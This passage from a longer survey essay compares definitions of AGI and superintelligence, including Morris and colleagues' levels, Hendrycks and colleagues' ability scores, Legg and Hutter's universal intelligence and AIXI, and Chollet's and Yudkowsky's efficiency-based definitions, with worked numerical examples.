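Morris and colleagues think Level 2, "Competent AGI", best fits most earlier ideas of AGI. The definition in OpenAI's Charter fits Level 4 better. People who use "AGI" for different thresholds can therefore say which level they mean when they claim it has arrived. The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, for example, argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGIs because they could do so many kinds of things. Morris and colleagues replied that generality isn't enough if a model often gets mathematics wrong, and put those models at Level 1.

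The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is rated against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible for a single task, since writing a better essay than someone who can't write proves little. Over many tasks, though, it sets a standard that no person meets. A Competent AGI would draft contracts as well as the median lawyer, read X-rays as well as the median radiologist and play bridge as well as the median bridge player. Most people can reach that level in only a few fields.

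Genewein and colleagues equate what they call AGI with this level, but they also describe it as roughly as intelligent as a single human, and the two descriptions don't fit together well. They accept that a system that matched human experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, even if it never surpassed them.

Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, have since proposed comparing AI systems instead with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The median member of that sample may barely know the rules of chess, so a weak chess program could reach the 50th percentile. To reach it under the 2023 levels, the program would have to match the median person who can play.

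The top level also doesn't show how well a system performs tasks that no human can do. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might do some of these tasks, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. A system with any success at these would outperform 100% of humans. One that understood one whale call in fifty would therefore count as superhuman at understanding whales, even though it couldn't understand most calls.

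### How general is general

The grid has many rows for performance but only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five levels of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). At the highest level, a system can do all human cognitive tasks in every domain. Their criticism seems right, because many degrees of generality lie between a program that plays chess and one that can do nearly anything.

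Morris and colleagues say a general system has to reach the required performance on "most" cognitive tasks. They write that passing "the majority" of a suitable benchmark would be enough for practical purposes, but in a footnote they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since individual people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. They also write that a system isn't an AGI at a given level if there are several tasks that people can typically do and it can't. So their "most" is closer to Bostrom's "virtually all" than to 51%.

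Morris and colleagues didn't propose a benchmark, and a system's rating can depend heavily on which one people choose. According to an explainer in The Conversation, DALL-E might count as Virtuoso, because it produces images that 99% of people couldn't draw, or as Emerging, because it makes mistakes no person would, such as malformed hands. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert, but added that it might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts well enough to get its best work.

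*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. It also notes that choosing benchmarks, certifying systems and revising the levels remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them. This matters more than it would for most academic definitions because the lab builds systems that the levels would rate.

### Ten abilities

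Hendrycks and colleagues specify in more detail which tasks count. They define an AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human cognition, which psychologists developed through a century of research on mental tests. They mainly used factor analysis, in which researchers give many tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. The model divides general intelligence into broad abilities of this kind, and divides those into narrower ones.

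Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from it, each worth up to 10% of an "AGI score". They scored OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5, released in 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
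| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval, including not making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn from recent experience and keep what was learned. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* calls this a form of "amnesia" and says developers compensate by letting a model take in very large amounts of text at once. This helps within a conversation, but the model has to read everything again the next time. The newsletter gives GPT-5's total as 58%, one percentage point higher than the paper does. Hendrycks and colleagues list scores for only these two models on their project page, so the table doesn't describe the systems of 2026.

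GPT-5's score of 57% depends on the weight given to each of the ten abilities, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% as intelligent as an adult. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Someone who thought memory storage was especially important might give it 28% and each of the other nine abilities 8%. GPT-5 would then score about 46%, without any change in what it could do.

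The weights don't affect what counts as AGI, however, because only a score of 100% qualifies. Each ability's contribution to the score is also capped, so a system that surpasses every mathematician would still fall short if it couldn't store new memories. This is the definition's main strength, because a person who couldn't store new memories would need constant care even if they were excellent at algebra.

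Using a model of human differences to list abilities risks leaving out some that a machine might lack. Factor analysis finds the abilities on which people vary, so it can miss anything that all healthy adults do about equally well. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by including some things that nearly everyone can do, such as knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete.

Another psychologically informed list, by Burnell and colleagues, has a different set of ten headings: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues have no heading for social cognition. Its nearest equivalent in their list is "theory of mind", one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning. A system with no understanding of other people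 could therefore lose very little on their list but fail a whole heading on the other. Burnell and colleagues don't add the headings together. They propose reporting a profile of the percentage of people the system outperforms on each, and they describe a system that is below the median on even one as having significant weaknesses.

Only Burnell and colleagues' list includes physical skill, as motor control, which they put under generation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed five tasks for judging AGI, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A system could have every ability that Hendrycks and colleagues test and still fail this task because it has no hands. Their test excludes physical skill because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors, though that quality matters to an employer who needs a cook.

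### Outperforming a whole research field

Definitions of superintelligence need a higher standard than an educated adult. Of the definitions here that give numbers, the one by Genewein and colleagues is the most demanding. It requires an ASI to exceed large groups of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and cultural artefacts, such as textbooks, available in 2010. They compare such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI would reliably outperform such groups, and do so perhaps ten times faster or more.

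They chose a group partly because of how AI systems work. A single ASI might consist of millions of copies acting at once, so it is hard to decide whether to compare it with one person or a crowd. Comparing it with a very large crowd avoids the question. They count the best result the crowd could achieve, whether it comes from the most talented member or from a team of the ideal size. Ten thousand novelists writing together would probably produce a bad novel, so without this provision an ASI could too easily outperform the crowd at fiction.

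Genewein and colleagues offer this as an approximate boundary. They believe that intelligence forms a continuum, an idea they take from universal intelligence, which measures an agent's average performance over all computable environments. If they are right, a system only has to be far above AGI on that continuum to count as ASI.

### Four things to specify

Each of these definitions compares a system with people, so each has to specify the people, the tasks, the margin, and the tools and time allowed. The definitions differ on these points.

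| Definition | Which people | Which tasks | Margin | Tools and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Great | Not stated |
| Bostrom's superintelligence, 2014 | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | Great | Not stated |
| OpenAI Charter's AGI | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Any | Not stated |
| Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI | The median adult who has the skill | Most cognitive tasks | None; equalling is enough | Left open |
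| Morris and colleagues' ASI | Everyone | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any | Left open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | A well-educated adult | All ten abilities | None; equalling is enough | Speed is one of the ten abilities |
| Genewein and colleagues' ASI | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all | Reliably better, and about ten times faster | The experts get ten years and 2010 technology |

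The margin is the easiest of the four to overlook. A percentile shows rank but not distance. A system that narrowly beats the world's best chess player and one that could beat her after starting without a rook both outperform 100% of humans, so a system could meet Morris and colleagues' definition of ASI while being only slightly better than the best people. Bostrom's "greatly" requires distance, but there is no unit for it, and it is hard to imagine one for general wisdom. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest human score on every ability, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to estimate. The highest score in a sample depends on which people happen to be in it.

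Genewein and colleagues count people and years, which avoids the need for a unit of intelligence. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years would put in 300,000 person-years, so outperforming them implies a wide margin over any individual. This works well for problems where extra people help, such as designing a new aircraft. It adds little for chess, because a crowd of grandmasters isn't much stronger than its best player, so the margin comes mainly from the speed requirement.

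Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that fixes a bug in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. They would measure speed separately, because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, speed counts for a tenth of the score.

Tools also complicate comparisons between AI systems and people. Burnell and colleagues propose testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, because people will use it that way and the parts may be impossible to separate. They acknowledge that the same model then seems to become more intelligent when engineers give it better software, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools also stop some tests from measuring what they were meant to measure. For example, if a system can search the internet, a quiz about historical events tests its ability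 to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues require, at a minimum, that the people in the comparison get the same tools as the machine.

Morris and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that the answer may vary by task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for instance, it makes sense to compare it with a human driver whose car has modern safety features, because it would replace that driver.

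### A system that excels in 17 of 20 domains

Suppose a test divides cognitive work into 20 equally important domains. A system far surpasses the best human in 17 of them, equals the median skilled adult in two, and falls below that median in one. Whether the system meets a definition depends on how many domains the definition requires and how well the system must do in each.

| The system must... | Domains where it does | In "most"? | In "virtually all"? | In "all"? |
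|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best human | 17 of 20 (85%) | Yes | Probably not | No |
| At least equal the median | 19 of 20 (95%) | Yes | Probably | No |

"Virtually all" is the only one of the three without a definite answer. Someone who had read 17 volumes of a 20-volume encyclopaedia would be exaggerating if they claimed to have read virtually all of it, but few people would object to the claim if they had read 19.

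The system is probably not a superintelligence by Bostrom's 1998 definition, since it surpasses the best brains in only 17 domains. His 2014 wording gives the same result even if "humans" means average humans, because the system only equals the median in two domains rather than greatly exceeding it. Genewein and colleagues' definition also includes the phrase "virtually all", so the three exceptions would probably rule the system out regardless of how it compares with the thirty thousand imagined experts.

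Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI requires a system to match a well-educated adult in all ten domains they test. A system that nobody alive could compete with in 17 other domains would not even be an AGI if it fell short in one of these ten.

The result is strangest under Morris and colleagues' levels, where the system's level depends on the share of tasks a general system must master, which they left open. If 85% is enough, the system is a Level 5 ASI. If the share is 90%, an example they mention without adopting it, the system is only at Level 2, Competent AGI, because it is at the median in two domains. If the share is above 95%, it is at best an Emerging AGI, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023. Changing the required share by about ten percentage points therefore moves the system across almost the whole scale. The levels work better for systems whose abilities are fairly even,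 but Morris and colleagues expect the abilities of real systems to be uneven.

Judging whether a system outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", as the OpenAI Charter requires, means weighting each kind of work by its economic value. A system that outperforms humans at everything except writing limericks would meet this standard, but one that outperforms them at everything except dealing with clients would not if dealing with clients accounts for more than half of what employers pay for.

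Jobs also combine domains. If each job required five of the 20 domains, chosen at random, 75% of jobs would not require the domain where the system is below the median, but only about 40% would require none of the three in which it fails to beat the best human. A machine that is superhuman in 85% of domains may therefore be superhuman in every domain required for fewer than half of all jobs. However, real jobs aren't random combinations, and a system could do a job superbly while being mediocre at part of it.

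The number of domains, 20, is also the test designers' choice. If they split the weak domain into four, the same system would beat the best human in 17 of 23 domains, or 74%, and at least equal the median in 19 of 23, or 83%. A definition based on a share of domains therefore has to specify the list of domains as well.

### The moving yardstick

Hendrycks and colleagues complain that AGI is "a constantly moving goalpost" because people change the criteria whenever AI meets them. Publishing a list of tests and keeping to it would solve that problem. Genewein and colleagues point out that a standard based on human performance would shift even if its wording stayed the same, because people become more capable as their tools, textbooks and education improve. An engineer with a computer can do calculations that a whole office with slide rules could not, so a machine that outperforms engineers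 in one decade may not outperform them in the next.

The comparison fails if people may use any tool they can make, because they could meet every challenge by building an ASI and asking it to do the task. Nothing could then outperform people, so by definition no ASI could exist, however capable machines became. Burnell and colleagues' rule about equal tools doesn't prevent this by itself. If the most important tool is the AI system being tested, giving it to people too removes the difference the test is meant to measure.

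This is why Genewein and colleagues restrict their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. They think ten years with such technology would not be enough for the experts to build an ASI first. That is a guess about how hard an ASI is to build, and the definition would be safer if it instead forbade the experts to build AI systems for the purpose.

Fixing a date keeps the threshold stable, so a system that counts as an ASI today will still count after people get better software. But a fixed threshold becomes easier to pass over time. A future research team with the ordinary tools of its time might outperform the experts of 2010 at many tasks, and so might a machine no better than that team. "Superintelligence" might then include machines that don't surpass the people living with them, although identifying machines that do was much of the reason for comparing machines with people. Someone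 who cares about that would want to update the year occasionally, while still excluding AI from the experts' tools.

Nobody can run the experiment, either, because it would require tens of thousands of experts to forget everything they had learned since 2010. Past research can serve as a rough substitute. If a system achieved in one year what a large research field had achieved in the ten years before 2010, that would be good evidence, provided the system hadn't learned the answers from the field's papers.

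Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition without a date. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people, who may use any tools they like. A system that beat every human expert at diagnosis could fall short of this standard if it did better with people's help because they sometimes caught mistakes that it missed. Genewein and colleagues note that the standard could be much higher if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities far into the range of superintelligence.

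They rejected this definition partly because its name is misleading. Even if people could add no cognitive work to a powerful ASI, people would still have to use it to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile. A different name would mostly resolve that objection. Showing that people add nothing would be harder, because a failed collaboration might only mean that nobody had yet found a good way for the people and the system to work together.

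## Capability defined without reference to people

A definition of capability that doesn't refer to people sets a standard that stays the same as people improve, and it can apply to any agent, including a chatbot, a dog, a fly or an extraterrestrial. Legg and Hutter (2007) made the best-known attempt at such a definition in *Universal Intelligence*, with a formula that gives every possible agent a single score. Other definitions also take into account what an agent needed to get its results, such as prior knowledge, practice or computing power.

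### Why leave people out

An IQ score compares a person with a large group whose average is defined as 100. Legg and Hutter thought this would work badly for machines, because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and new technology would keep changing the average. Intelligence tests for people also include tasks such as remembering numbers, which are too easy for a computer to be a good measure of its intelligence.

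Psychologists who test animals have a similar problem. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so an experimenter who only shows them pictures may underestimate their intelligence. Biological success is no better as a standard. Legg and Hutter point out that if intelligence were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

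Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what expert definitions of intelligence have in common and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula defines each part of this phrase precisely.

### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. Formally, the agent is a rule, written $\pi$, that gives the probability of each action after any possible history of observations, rewards and actions. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works internally, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

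The reward replaces an explicit goal, because an experimenter can't explain a goal in words to every agent. Dog trainers use treats instead, and the same method works for a program that understands no language.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and an agent that keeps track of the results will discover this.

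The next step is to turn a long series of rewards into one number. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, earning an average of 0.2 per round, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at some rate, but somebody has to choose that rate, which determines how patient an intelligent agent should be.

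Legg and Hutter avoid this by considering only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. An agent's success in an environment $\mu$ is then simply its expected total reward:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$, and $\mathbf{E}$ means the average over all chance outcomes. The question of patience partly remains, because each environment now has its own schedule of early and late rewards.

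### Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter interpret a "wide range of environments" as every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many of these, so giving them all the same weight would not produce a finite total.

Universal intelligence gives simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces the first four numbers, and its fifth is 58. An examiner who marks 58 wrong is rewarding people for choosing the simpler rule. The weights are meant to reward agents for the same habit.

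Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, measures simplicity by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A typical random string of that length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. The complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

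Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment could be extremely complex but give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that did nothing would succeed.

The universal intelligence of an agent, written $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the sum of its expected rewards in all these environments, each multiplied by the environment's weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

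$E$ is the set of all the environments. Deep Blue would get a lot of reward in the chess environment and very little elsewhere, so its total would be very low. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations would do better, because it can exploit basic patterns in many environments. A program that also looks two steps ahead would do better still. For example, it could learn to climb a playground slide, which gives no immediate reward, because sliding down gives more reward than resting at the bottom.

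### AIXI

The formula for universal intelligence derives from Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones. After each observation it updates these probabilities, then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It explores when it expects the information gained to increase its total reward, and otherwise uses what it has already learned.

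AIXI doesn't do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "no" loses it, except that anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round gets shot. An intelligent player will have noticed the pattern by then and will say "yes", while a player who missed it might say "no" and live. AIXI does best only in the weighted total over all environments, where a less intelligent player's lucky results don't make up for worse results elsewhere.

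Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Proving that a program is the shortest that produces some result requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general method for telling which of those will eventually stop and which will run forever. AIXI's starting probabilities depend on these complexities. Even with them, working through all the possible futures would be hopelessly slow. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions require very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal gain in intelligence.

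The formula for universal intelligence also contains $K$, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score either. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to defining a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians can check for many. Defining randomness as passing a fixed set of checks would be worse, because someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Similarly, researchers could test an agent on a large sample of environments and treat the result as an estimate. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building such a test is not straightforward.

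### Two agents in two environments

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, so that the sum can be done by hand. Agent X expects a total reward of 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, while agent Y expects 0.3 in A and 0.9 in B. If A has a complexity of 1 bit and B of 3 bits, their weights are $2^{-1} = 0.5$ and $2^{-3} = 0.125$.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| A takes 1 bit, B takes 3 bits | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 = **0.475** | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.125 × 0.9 = **0.2625** |
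| A takes 3 bits, B takes 1 bit | 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = **0.2125** | 0.125 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = **0.4875** |

X is clearly more intelligent with the first pair of complexities and Y with the second, although the agents do the same things in both rows. If the environments had equal weight, Y would be slightly ahead, since its rewards add up to 1.2 and X's to 1.1.

### The choice of reference machine

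The complexities can change in this way because a program's length depends on the computer that runs it. A programming language designed for chess players might have a one-word command for setting up the board, while another language would need a page of instructions. $K$ is therefore relative to a chosen computer, called the reference machine.

The choice of reference machine can change how universal intelligence ranks agents, although mathematicians usually consider it harmless. Any universal computer can imitate any other by first running a translation program of fixed length, so changing the reference machine changes $K$ by no more than that length. A few dozen bits hardly matter for something that takes a million bits to describe, but even a few bits matter a great deal for the environments with the shortest descriptions, which universal intelligence weights most heavily. In the example,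 each complexity changes by two bits, which multiplies or divides a weight by four and reverses the ranking.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could alter the relative intelligence of agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be extreme. For any computable behaviour, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives a large weight to one environment. That environment works normally while the agent keeps to the chosen behaviour, but after the first deviation it never gives any reward again, which they call going to "hell". If the chosen behaviour is doing nothing, an AIXI based on this machine will do nothing for as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so, because it gives so much weight to the environment where any other action leads to hell.

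An AIXI based on a suitably rigged machine scores almost as low as possible when measured with an ordinary machine, and an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible when measured with the rigged one. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence, a measure Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent, not even AIXI, can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Wherever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's. An agent that expected 0.95 in both A and B would beat X and Y in those two environments whatever the weights, but each of them would beat it in some other environment. Any overall ranking therefore needs weights, even if it includes a superintelligence.

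Defenders of the measure reply that the rigged machines are contrived and argue for using a simple, natural one. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, and they thought it wouldn't much affect the ranking of their own simple examples. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural.

But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but his calculation has no stable answer. Another suggestion is to accept only machines that need a short translation program to and from some standard machine. Someone would have to choose the standard machine, and the test may still accept some rigged ones, because rigging can take few bits. If an expected reward of only a thousandth of the maximum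 is enough to keep AIXI doing nothing, the rigged machine can imitate the standard one with about ten extra bits. For the standard machine to imitate the rigged one, the translation program has to include a description of the favoured behaviour, but "do nothing" takes few bits to describe.

The reply therefore works better for some comparisons than for others. It is hard to think of a reasonable reference machine on which an agent that acts at random would outrank one that learns from experience. But when two capable agents have different strengths, as X and Y do, a claim that one is more intelligent means little until somebody names the reference machine. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, now accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

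### Whether simple environments should count for more

Even with an agreed reference machine, one can ask why simplicity should determine the weights. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025), economists who study how to make decisions when data are missing, welcome judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They think that "simplicity" is vague, that people interpret it very differently, and that there is no serious foundation for believing simpler environments are more likely to be real. They say the universe seems to contain both simplicity and complexity, as when elementary particles combine to form galaxies.

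The complaint about vagueness doesn't apply to $K$, which is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. The galaxies are not a clear counterexample either, because a short program containing a few physical laws could in principle generate an elaborate universe. Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable, because weights on an infinite list can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so the environments with very long descriptions must all get tiny weights.

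But this argument applies only to the far end of the list. It doesn't show that a 1-bit environment should count four times as much as a 3-bit one, and the environments near the start have most of the weight. For those environments the objection seems right, because Legg and Hutter defend the principle mainly by saying that people generally consider it rational.

Election polls show how this could affect an agent's decisions. In the United States, their response rates are often below 2%. A simple hypothesis is that people who don't respond would vote like similar people who do. Contacting more people won't test this if the same kinds of people keep refusing. AIXI would keep every hypothesis that fits the data, not just the simplest. But if more data of the same kind can't separate them, its starting weights will keep affecting its forecast. Dominitz and Manski make this objection to Bayesian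 methods for missing data, which also start from such weights, and say there is often little credible basis for choosing them. They prefer weak assumptions and accept a range of possible answers.

Dominitz and Manski recommend ruling out any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They accept that no single way of choosing among the remaining actions is best. This is good advice for a pollster, but it doesn't produce a single score for intelligence. Ranking all agents on one scale requires picking a way to choose, and simplicity weighting is one option.

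### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Universal intelligence depends only on how much reward an agent earns. Legg and Hutter would accept an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as a successful agent, as long as it could solve a huge range of problems.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill programmed into a machine is not intelligence. An engineer can work out how to solve a type of IQ question and write the solution into a program. The program will then answer such questions, but the intelligence involved was the engineer's. Skill at chess suggests general intelligence in a person, who must have learned the game, but not in Deep Blue, whose engineers programmed it to play.

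He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking four things into account. Scope is the range of tasks. Priors are what is built into the system before it starts, and experience is the practice or data it then gets. Generalisation difficulty is how much the final test differs from practice. If two people who have never played cards each practise a new game for an hour and then play unfamiliar hands, the one who plays better has shown more intelligence. If they played the same hands they had practised, a good memory would be enough to play well.

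Developers can increase a system's skill at a task through priors, by writing in expert knowledge, or through experience, by adding data until the system has seen something close to every situation it will meet. Chollet describes a program that looks up the most similar past situation and repeats the response that worked. With unlimited training data, it could master any video game while hardly generalising.

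Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but only in a restricted version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. Its enormous amount of practice counts heavily against it under Chollet's measure, even though it was superhuman by a measure of skill.

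Under his definition, the intelligent system to assess is a network together with the algorithm that trains it. A trained network that no longer changes is only a "skill program", the product of learning. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about AIXI. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, they would compare it with a language model's design and training algorithm, or give AIXI the model's training data before comparing it with the finished model.

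Chollet's definition doesn't mention people, but he thinks its scope of tasks has to be chosen with reference to them. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale because he doubts that human intelligence is universal. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. He thinks tasks relevant to people are the only scope researchers can meaningfully study at present.

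A fair comparison with people also requires similar priors. Chollet proposes tests that assume only what people seem to know from birth, such as that objects persist, that some things act towards goals, and basic ideas about number and geometry. He built such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), from visual puzzles without words or learned symbols. He thinks systems with more built-in knowledge should not take it, because that knowledge could inflate their scores. This condition is hard to enforce on a language model trained on much of the internet, since it is difficult to tell how much of what the model has learned is relevant to a puzzle.

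*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. For example, many people would call a retired judge intelligent because she can decide hard cases wisely, even if she learns slowly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a narrower worry, that a benchmark made of one kind of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

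Chollet can easily answer the first objection, because he says he wants only a definition that guides research, not the "one true" definition. The second objection is to the puzzles, and a broader test could answer it without changing the definition.

### Yudkowsky's efficient optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, defined intelligence in two 2008 blog posts as efficient optimisation across domains. Optimisation here means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Its power is measured by the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and a smaller fraction means more powerful optimisation.

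Suppose there are 1,024 possible designs for a bridge and an engineer finds the best one. A random choice would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing as well. Since $1{,}024 = 2^{10}$, this is 10 bits of optimisation. Finding one of the four best designs would be 8 bits, because the chance of picking one of them at random is 1 in 256.

Efficiency means getting such results with few resources, including time and computing power. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings, but it took vast numbers of generations, so it is a powerful but inefficient optimiser. The condition about domains excludes specialists such as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, but not people, who can learn to build both.

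Yudkowsky's emphasis on efficiency conflicts directly with Legg and Hutter's definition, which leaves out computing resources. They argue that if limits on resources are unavoidable, the definition doesn't need to mention them, and that if someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines are intelligent. They add that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that the rat's brain would still be better designed. AIXI illustrates how much the two definitions differ. It has the highest possible universal intelligence, but it needs unlimited computation, which makes it about as inefficient as an agent can be.

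Universal intelligence includes efficiency with data, because an agent that learns quickly starts earning high rewards sooner. An agent that learned from very few examples by doing an enormous amount of calculation on each would be efficient in Chollet's sense but not in Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky's definition has a problem similar to the reference-machine problem. Any outcome is the best one under some order of preference, so a boulder that rolls into a ditch counts as a perfect optimiser if an observer takes being in the ditch as its goal. The observer needs independent evidence of a goal, such as the agent reaching the same result from many starting points. The number of bits also depends on how outcomes are counted. Someone who treats every cable arrangement of a suspension bridge as a separate design, but all beam bridges as one, will get a different figure for the same achievement than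 someone who groups the designs another way.

### What "super" would mean on these scales

None of these definitions includes a point at which superintelligence begins, though each allows for a highest possible performance.

| Measure | What raises an agent's score | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | More reward over all computable environments, especially simple ones | AIXI's score, which is below 1 |
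| Skill-acquisition efficiency | More skill from less built-in knowledge and practice | What the available knowledge and practice allow anyone to infer |
| Efficient optimisation | Better outcomes from fewer resources, in more domains | The best possible outcome, for the least resources that physics allows |

AIXI can't score a full 1 because one computable environment gives no reward whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter proved that ordinary programs can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing the actions AIXI would take over a long enough initial period. Such a program would be a lookup table of the sort Legg and Hutter are prepared to call intelligent. Chollet would see it as an extreme case of skill supplied in advance by the programmer, so the two views disagree about whether a program near the top of Legg and Hutter's scale is intelligent at all.

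The scale's upper limit doesn't show where people fall on it, and Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and they think people may have no more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms. If so, a program could score far higher than people without being able to hold a conversation.

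The limit also makes it hard to say what "greatly exceeds" means. If people scored 0.6 and AIXI 0.9, nothing could score twice as high as people. A gain of 0.01 might come from slightly better play in one very simple environment or from mastering a huge number of complicated ones. Bits of optimisation are a clearer unit, since each extra bit halves the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, but nobody has said how many extra bits would make an agent superintelligent.

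Genewein and colleagues give only an approximate boundary for ASI because they treat this scale as a continuum, but whether it is continuous can depend on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where the first action leads either to full reward forever or to no reward. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

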